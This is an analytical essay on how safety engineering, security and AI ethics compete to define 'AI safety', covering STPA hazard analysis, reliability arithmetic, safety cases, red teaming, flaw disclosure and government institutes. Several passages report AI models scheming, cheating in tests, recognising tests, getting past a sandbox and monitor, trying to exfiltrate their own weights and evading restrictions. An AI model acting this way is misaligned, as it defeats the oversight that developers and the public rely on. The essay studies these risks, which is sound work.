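This procedure works poorly for the disasters that alignment specialists fear most. If all of humanity could be lost, even a minute probability gives a risk so large that no precaution looks excessive. Feakins and colleagues think the British rule eases the problem, but it is hard to see how, since no cost is grossly disproportionate to an unlimited loss.

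Researchers also disagree about which hazards count. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, considered only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm. Engineers in other industries record such flaws in a hazard log and track them from the start.

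Older hazard analysis focuses mainly on parts that break. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that accidents also happen when every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. Her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. In the example, a monitoring program watches the agent, and a human reviewer can block the agent's outgoing data. The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe.

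| Type of unsafe control | What might happen with the reviewer's block |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The reviewer lets the weights leave |
| Someone takes it when they should not | The reviewer blocks an urgent security fix |
| The timing is wrong | The reviewer blocks the connection after the data has gone |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The reviewer restores access before anyone has found the cause |

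Finally, the analyst looks for causes, which can exist even when no component has failed. The reviewer may get 500 alerts a day, or may see a summary that omits the destination address. Or the reviewer may rely on the monitor to catch anything serious, when its designers expected the reviewer to do that.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned STPA into a guideline for AI that covers development as well as use. The studies show that STPA finds problems, but not that companies using it have fewer accidents. STPA still probably transfers to AI better than most engineering methods, because the analyst can treat the model as an unreliable controller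 without understanding its inner workings.

### How much testing would be enough?

Engineers also have to decide how reliable a protective function must be. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the scale for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. The standard has a parallel scale, in failures per hour, for functions that work continuously. The last two columns of the table below show how much testing without a dangerous failure would give 95% confidence that a function reaches each level.

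| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free uses required | Failure-free time required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 30 | About 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 300 | About 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 3,000 | About 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 30,000 | About 34,000 years |

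The level applies to the protective function, not the AI model. If the company expects its agent to try to send out the weights ten times a year and will tolerate one success in 50 years, the block must cut the risk by a factor of 500, which puts it in SIL 2. AISI's weakest sandbox and its monitor, treated as one protective function, would fall well short of even SIL 1, since Claude Mythos 5.2 got past them in 45% of its attempts. A company's real defences should be better.

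The figures for testing time come from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁸, testers need a period so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

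The test would last about 34,000 years, or about 54,000 if one failure occurred.

AI developers can copy their product, which gives them an advantage over nuclear engineers. A million copies of an agent would accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in less than two weeks. But the result would be valid only if the test resembled real use, and recent models often identify the situation as a possible test. The copies also share every flaw, so a million of them doing similar tasks may reveal little more than a few would. The count restarts whenever the developer retrains the model. The same arithmetic limits ordinary evaluations. If a model had never cheated in AISI's 475 runs, testers could have concluded only that its cheating rate in that situation was below about 0.6%.

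Engineers cannot test for thousands of years, so they argue from the design. Suppose a train has two independent brakes, each of which fails once in 10⁴ hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. Testing whether one brake meets its 10⁻⁴ rate takes about 30,000 hours, or four months with ten brakes on test at once. The multiplication works only if nothing can disable both brakes together, so engineers spend much of their effort on keeping them separate. Aircraft, as Feakins and colleagues put it, are likewise safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. Tests such as the one for bird strikes on propellers support the argument from design but cannot replace it.

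An engineer has much less basis for arguing that a trained neural network is safe. Nobody wrote the rules the network follows, so engineers can't check them one by one, and it has no equivalent of the two brakes because the same weights contribute to most of what it does. A developer can add a second model as a monitor, but if the two learned from similar data, one cleverly worded input may make both fail. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, were already hard to apply to simpler programs. Feakins and colleagues expect difficulty applying them to general-purpose networks. Better proof tools would help only partly, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, and nobody has one for "behave safely".

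Developers can still make a design argument about everything around the model, including its permissions, its network connections and the people who supervise it. Engineering methods transfer well to these parts of the system, but they help less when the model's answer is itself dangerous, such as usable instructions for a weapon.

### A safety case under review

To write a safety case, the developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram so that a reviewer can find weak steps. They start the case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

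Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The conclusion follows if two premises are true. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as tests indicate.

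Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) challenged the first premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Of the two, only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a scheming model with the same access could presumably do the same on purpose.

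The reviewers also found gaps that an engineer in another industry would notice at once. The published case does not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" includes its tools and memory. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research group or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was published without a hazard analysis. Another problem is specific to AI. The case depends on the model lacking situational awareness, but developers want to increase that awareness because it makes products more useful.

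These reviewers also have a stake in the matter, because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the review method they used and recommend. They acknowledge its limits, though, reporting that a formal technique for weighing evidence gave results that were "not directly useful". Their review is good evidence that engineers can critique a safety case, but it does not show that they could have written a sound one for the same model.

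### Whose words are they?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks the developers' use of engineering terms does real damage. Khlaaf and Myers West call it "safety revisionism". Their main example is an earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, which set a target for a model's robustness "based on a safety case". In engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the developer then uses a safety case to show that the system stays within that limit. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case sets the limit itself and also provides the evidence that the system meets it.

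Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to at most about one death per 10,000 people a year, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. An AI company's promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" includes no numerical limit and has no public body's backing. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, where they fear that officials will hear a familiar term and assume that a system meets the usual standard.

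In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025), of Delft University of Technology, rejects the idea that a model can be safe by itself. Dobbe follows Leveson in separating reliability from safety. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people. A weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe also uses Leveson's phrase "curse of flexibility" for the way developers keep adding to software until nobody fully understands it. The strength of steel limits what a bridge-builder can attempt, but software has no such limit. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

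Dobbe is right that a safety claim needs a context, but the conclusion goes too far. Someone still has to decide whether to release a general-purpose model, and tests of the model alone can reveal some failures that are dangerous in nearly every context, such as helping a stranger make a nerve agent.

The developers' policies contain a partial reply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says AI is changing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests or protections will be enough, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each stage. It also says outside bodies should ideally judge whether the argument is adequate. Anthropic thus concedes much of what Khlaaf and Myers West say about who should decide. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

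Some alignment researchers reject the comparison with aircraft altogether, because a scheming model might try to fool its inspectors, as might a criminal using an obedient model. This objection is serious for SILs, whose calculations assume that failures happen at random, whereas an opponent looks for the weakest point and attacks it repeatedly. The objection is weaker against STPA, because an analyst can include a hostile controller in the diagram.

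In a remark collected in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicts "bad epistemic effects" when researchers set out to argue that a model is safe, and would rather they wrote reports on its risks. One reader replied that renaming the document would hardly make a company more candid. Engineers mostly share Greenblatt's concern. They call a case written to get a signature "paper safety", and their remedy is to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim may be false, and answer each one.

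### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

If safety engineers have the right methods, AI safety might be part of their discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this view the Engineering Conception. In the version they examine, safety engineering has a distinctive set of methods, and work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies them to AI. They accept that much existing research fits this definition, including work on unusual inputs and badly specified rewards.

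Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the definition leaves out too much. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power and someone who drafts a licensing scheme based on computing power may both help to prevent harm, but neither is doing engineering. If funders and governments adopted the Engineering Conception, they would neglect such work and the people who do it, and developers could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring this work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous agents. They prefer the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

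Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection succeeds against a narrow idea of engineering, but it is weaker against Leveson's, which already includes management, law, certification and public opinion and could easily include a licensing scheme. They also recognise that many engineers claim only that AI developers should learn from engineering. Kirk-Giannini is a philosopher who has written some of the theory that the Engineering Conception would exclude, so their objection is also partly boundary work.

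The argument for the Safety Conception also relies on a comparison between two research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it should prevent, and the other has extra restrictions. It is almost true by definition that the first prevents more harm. Estimating how much harm a project will prevent is harder, and hazard analysis is one of the few established ways to begin. A broad definition of the field may well be right for deciding who should do research or give advice, but it does not settle who is competent to approve a system for release.

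### How far have developers and governments gone?

Interest in safety cases for AI grew quickly in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explored how developers could use safety cases. AISI made them a research topic and has since written templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in that template rests directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. They also think most of this work starts too late, when the model is finished and the question is whether to release it.

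Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind writes a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The case supplements an assessment of the risk that remains after protections, which is closer to normal engineering practice than the wording Khlaaf and Myers West criticised. An internal body then decides whether that risk is acceptable. The framework sets no numerical limit. One factor in the decision is whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, a comparison that an aircraft maker could not use to justify a weak wing.

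The framework also has a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which require a risk assessment but no safety case. Stealth and situational awareness are now in that tier, although the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case was about them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as better but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

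Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's list of updates shows that on 10 February 2026 its policy still called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy introduced Risk Reports, which describe a model's abilities, the main threats and the company's protections, and assess whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, but will not commit to following it alone because less careful competitors could then set the pace of development. A Risk Report can contain everything a safety case does, but the company that profits from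 the model also decides whether the benefits justify the risk.

Standards bodies have concentrated on AI in machinery. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment run by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The second resembles a plain network block around a coding agent. The testing company Nemko points out that the document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

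A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will go further by including requirements in its first part. The other two parts will contain guidance and examples. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Carmakers already have a more demanding document, ISO's 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, which includes requirements for conformity and explains how the industry's existing functional safety standard applies to AI. None of these documents was written to address the risk that a chatbot might help someone build a weapon.

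### Should a licensed engineer be in charge?

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has claimed some of this work for its members. In August 2021 it wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was drafting a framework for managing AI risk. NSPE asked that the framework include a licensed professional engineer, or someone who has comparable education and experience and has passed a comparable exam. This person could approve or reject aspects of an AI project to protect the public. In Abbott's terms, this would subordinate the machine-learning researchers. NIST published the framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance, so it cannot reserve work for anyone.

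NSPE extended its claim in a September 2023 position statement, saying that everyone who designs, develops or oversees AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of an engineering licence. The current version adds those who deploy it. The American Society of Civil Engineers (2024) makes the more defensive claim that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement in civil engineering, which protects work its members already control.

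A licence would give engineers a personal reason to refuse a dangerous design, because they could lose the right to practise for approving one. But the United States dropped its licensing exam for software engineers in 2019 because so few people took it.

Licensing would also affect who could do the job. Under the American rules, an engineer who takes responsibility for a project must be in "responsible charge" of it. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* explains this as direct control and personal supervision from conception to completion. Reviewing the documents afterwards is not enough. An outside evaluator who first sees a model a few weeks before release could not meet that rule. An engineer involved from the start could, but would probably work for the developer.

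## How much of AI safety is security work?

Security professionals plan for determined opponents, which safety engineers' reliability figures don't account for. They claim AI safety work because many of the harms people fear from AI involve such an opponent, for example a thief who copies a model, a fraudster who uses one, or a saboteur who tampers with its training data. Security professionals have decades of experience with opponents like these, which most machine-learning researchers lack.

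*From Firewalls to Frontiers (2025)* argues that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of what security teams already do. Security teams would hire some AI experts, and AI red teams would start testing the ordinary software around a model. AI red teaming would then be a specialty within an established occupation, as cardiology is within medicine. The advice to AI red teams seems sound, since an attacker who can get into an unsecured customer database directly doesn't need to manipulate the chatbot.

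### With and without an attacker

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), a paper by three Ohio State University researchers, separates the two fields by whether harm is intended. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. It defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore has three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

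They illustrate the difference with Alice, who sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can calculate a new checksum to match, however carefully Alice designed the checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k* shared only with Bob, written MAC(*m*, *k*).

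Many AI problems are easy to classify as safety or security. It is a safety problem if a medical model misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, and a security problem if someone has poisoned the model's training data to skew the diagnosis. One kind of problem can also lead to the other, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it.

Misuse is harder to classify. When a user tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues call it a security failure, because the user deliberately got past the chatbot's filters. If the chatbot has no filters and the user just asks for the code, it isn't a safety failure under their definition, because the user intends harm, and it isn't clearly a security failure either, because nobody has attacked the system. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 avoids this difficulty by counting malicious use as part of safety.

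A model that itself gets around a restriction, as some of Anthropic's did in 2026, is even harder to classify. Lin and colleagues have human adversaries in mind, such as criminals, states and disloyal employees, and they put misaligned objectives under safety. But their own example suggests that such a model is a security problem. Noise on the line does not change when Alice adds a checksum, whereas a model that tries another route when blocked is adapting to the defence as Eve would, whatever it intends.

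Asking whether the threat adapts to the defence may be a more useful way to decide whom to call. If it does, security professionals should design the barriers, but alignment specialists are still needed to find out why the model kept trying to get past them. A developer can also retrain a model, unlike a human intruder, so a company that treated its model purely as an intruder would neglect one of its best remedies.

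### How red teaming changed

Red teaming is older than computer security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* traces it to early 19th-century Prussian military war games. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, which turned an improvised practice into a systematic way of challenging accepted views.

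Security professionals had meanwhile adopted the term "red teaming". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes their version, in which the attackers avoid lasting damage and a blue team may respond. It also suggests that red teaming would benefit AI technologies generally.

AI developers adopted red-teaming but often changed what it tests. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem (2024)* observes that the term increasingly means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers. A security red team tests an organisation, including its staff and its response to an intrusion, but an AI red team may test only the model.

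Success also became harder to define. A security red team succeeds if it reaches the payroll records, for example, but whether an answer about medication is harmful depends on who asked and what they will do with it. Neither security professionals nor machine-learning researchers are specially trained to judge that. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI (2024)* proposes that teams specify what they are testing, which threat they have in mind, what vulnerability they hope to find and how they will judge success. Any established security team would expect to settle these points before starting work.

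The term "red teaming" is popular even though it is used loosely. Companies advertise that red teamers have tested a new product, and an American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to share the results of red-team safety tests. Governments and companies have thus recognised a method from the security profession, or at least its name, without reserving the work for security professionals.

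### Bug reports and stolen weights

Someone who finds a vulnerability in ordinary software usually tells the vendor privately and gives it time to issue a fix before publishing the details. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A bug bounty adds a payment for valid reports. Some vendors also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

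Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to see how far they had adopted these practices. Of these vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no public channel. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table below shows how policies treated the specific problems they named.

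| Reported problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that the model then follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

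The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer reports that resemble ordinary security problems, and they have practical reasons. Google explains that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes some that "cannot be fixed directly". Coordinated disclosure is designed for problems that can be fixed by the end of the waiting period, and a researcher has little reason to wait if no fix is coming.

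Some companies are more welcoming. Anthropic invites reports on any safety concern about its models. Piao and colleagues also found 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine generally paid more for AI problems of comparable severity, and four paid less.

Protecting model weights required less adaptation because weights are files, and security professionals already know a great deal about preventing file theft. Companies also have a commercial motive to protect weights, which Google's policy describes as sensitive intellectual property. The safety concern is that a thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A less familiar threat is that an AI agent with access to its own weights could steal them.

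In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of colleagues proposed a system for outsiders to disclose flaws they find in general-purpose AI. According to Piao and colleagues, reformers want standardised reporting, legal protection, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. Relays matter because one flaw can affect several companies' models and the products other firms build on them.

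The following year, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented a working version of the reporting system in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They first compared 12 existing systems and found that forms ranged from seven fields to 53 and that only three allowed anonymous reports. They saw little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

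Their system accepts any "flaw", meaning conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is broader than a vulnerability and requires no attacker. The form begins with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

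If someone answers yes to the last question, the system stops the ordinary submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and chooses who should receive the report, and the system sends every recipient the same machine-readable version. The question about bad intent is the old distinction between safety and security, used here only to help decide which details to collect and where to send the report.

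Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which should help with adoption. They have not yet measured whether the system leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. A better form also cannot give researchers legal protection. Safe harbour promises appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of the others, but the company usually writes the promise and can change it.

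### Governments take up the word "security"

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

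That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The new name doesn't mention security either, but Lutnick told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence exerted through adversaries' AI systems. CAISI remained part of NIST, the standards agency, and became the industry's main government contact for testing.

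Neither government reserved work for people with security training. The British institute kept its research staff and gained partners. In Abbott's terms, security professionals strengthened their claim to the work in public opinion, but much less in law.

### The intelligence agencies

The American government went further in October 2026, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, would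 help lead it. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but he is a lawyer by training and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. His appointment therefore gave the intelligence agencies authority without putting a security professional in charge.

One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), was already more involved in AI safety than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused it. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a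 more cautious account from Reuters, in which the agency was considering limits.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

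This was coordinated disclosure on an unusually large scale. No single vendor can patch a weakness in mathematics, so everyone who relies on the affected encryption has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs by mid-2027. The government acted like the bodies that help software companies coordinate their response to a shared vulnerability.

Unlike those bodies, the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. A software vendor that receives a bug report generally wants the bug fixed, but a code-breaking agency may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. In this case the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weakness secret.

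VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls this something like "a secret regulatory regime" and considers the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the best models. It may be the only one with the staff and computers to do so, but outsiders cannot tell what its reviewers test for, or whether they look for anything besides threats to national security.

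### Accidents and social harms

Critics of the security framing say it leaves out harms without an attacker. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts the British institute's new remit with its 2023 one, which ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees the change at the American institute as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), objects to Britain's turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

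Defenders of both institutes reply that the work continued. Kyle said the British institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* likewise describes the American institute's core mission as continuing under a new name.

The British reply is convincing on accidents. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute has since tested whether models cheat and whether people can still monitor them, and both problems can arise without a human attacker. CAISI's instruction to study "demonstrable" risks is narrower, though experiments have now demonstrated some misbehaviour that was largely hypothetical a few years ago.

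The reply is much weaker on social harms. A government can reasonably give discrimination to another regulator, but it cannot drop bias from an institute's remit and claim that nothing has changed. Companies' policies have a similar gap. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that the policies mostly addressed technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful content. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists can see a chatbot's abusive answer more easily than a stolen database. Still, someone who reports abusive output through a company's security channel may learn that it is out of scope, and an institute that does not focus on bias is unlikely to take up a complaint about discrimination.

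## Why do AI ethicists contest the term "AI safety"?

Many AI ethicists object that "AI safety", as companies and governments tend to use the term, leaves out harms that ethicists study, including discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers, or ranks them below disasters that haven't happened yet. An AI system can cause such harm even when it is reliable and secure. For example, a bank's software can turn down good borrowers because of where they live without being attacked or malfunctioning.

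The choice of word affects whom governments and companies fund, hire and consult. People who understand models are the obvious experts if safety mainly means keeping control of very capable models. If it also covers wrongful arrests, sociologists and people who have been wrongly arrested know things that machine-learning researchers don't.

### Which harms count, and who understands them

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the AI ethics and AI safety fields publish. Some subjects appeared mostly or only in ethics papers, such as racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Ethicists also study the treatment of crowdworkers, the people who label training data for small fees.

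A benchmark can show whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, but not what the police do with a false match. To find that out, ethicists interview people, observe workplaces and study institutions. Some also involve affected people in designing a system. They call this approach sociotechnical because it treats the people and organisations around a piece of software as part of the system. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the expertise needed to reduce harm "often lies outside the companies that develop AI models". Safety and ethics researchers at a 2023 workshop noted that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, but did not settle what role those groups should have, according to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

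Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made the best-known statement of the ethicists' case in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that the article opposes a narrow technical approach and places AI's risks within the wider systems the technology belongs to. On this view, fixing the model is not enough, because much of the danger comes from how people and institutions use it. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes the article's claim that "only a sociotechnical approach" can limit AI's current and potential dangers. Because it includes potential dangers, the claim also covers future catastrophes, which alignment specialists regard as their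 own subject.

Lazar and Nelson wanted to widen the meaning of "AI safety". The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson led, gave them some precedent. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading "Safe and Effective Systems". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition also includes bias, misinformation and privacy.

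Other critics distrust the term itself. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) complained that even this speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Chen is the policy director of Data & Society, which researches technology's effects on society. The disagreement is partly tactical, because a broad definition could bring ethicists into officials' discussions of safety, but the people already there would probably still set the agenda.

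### The case for putting catastrophe first

Some people who worry about existential risk think a broad definition makes the term useless. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who called the merging of the two subjects a "purposeful confusion of terms". He contrasted the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator depicts enough Muslim women as mechanics. The comparison is unfair because it sets the worst harm from one subject against one of the mildest from the other.

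A better argument starts from Nick Bostrom's claim, as summarised in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), that the possible outcomes of superintelligent AI are so extreme that people must solve alignment before anyone builds it. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan and pay compensation, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Preventing loss of control also takes different skills from preventing discrimination, because a test for racial bias is unlikely to reveal whether a model would resist being shut down. Courts and regulators already deal with discrimination, however imperfectly, while few public bodies are responsible for loss of control. And if one word covers both problems, a company can advertise progress on the easier one as progress on "safety".

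This is a good reason to give catastrophic risk its own budget and specialists, but a weaker reason to leave social scientists out, because a catastrophe could easily begin with an organisation that ignores a warning so that it can launch before a rival. Safety engineers who follow Nancy Leveson have long studied failures of this kind.

Roytburg and Miller describe a further complaint from each side. Ethicists say that a focus on unlikely future disasters diverts money, talent and attention from present harms, which often fall on marginalised people. Engineers say that ethicists' recommendations can be too vague to use, since an engineer can't work out from a call for "justice" how to change a model's training.

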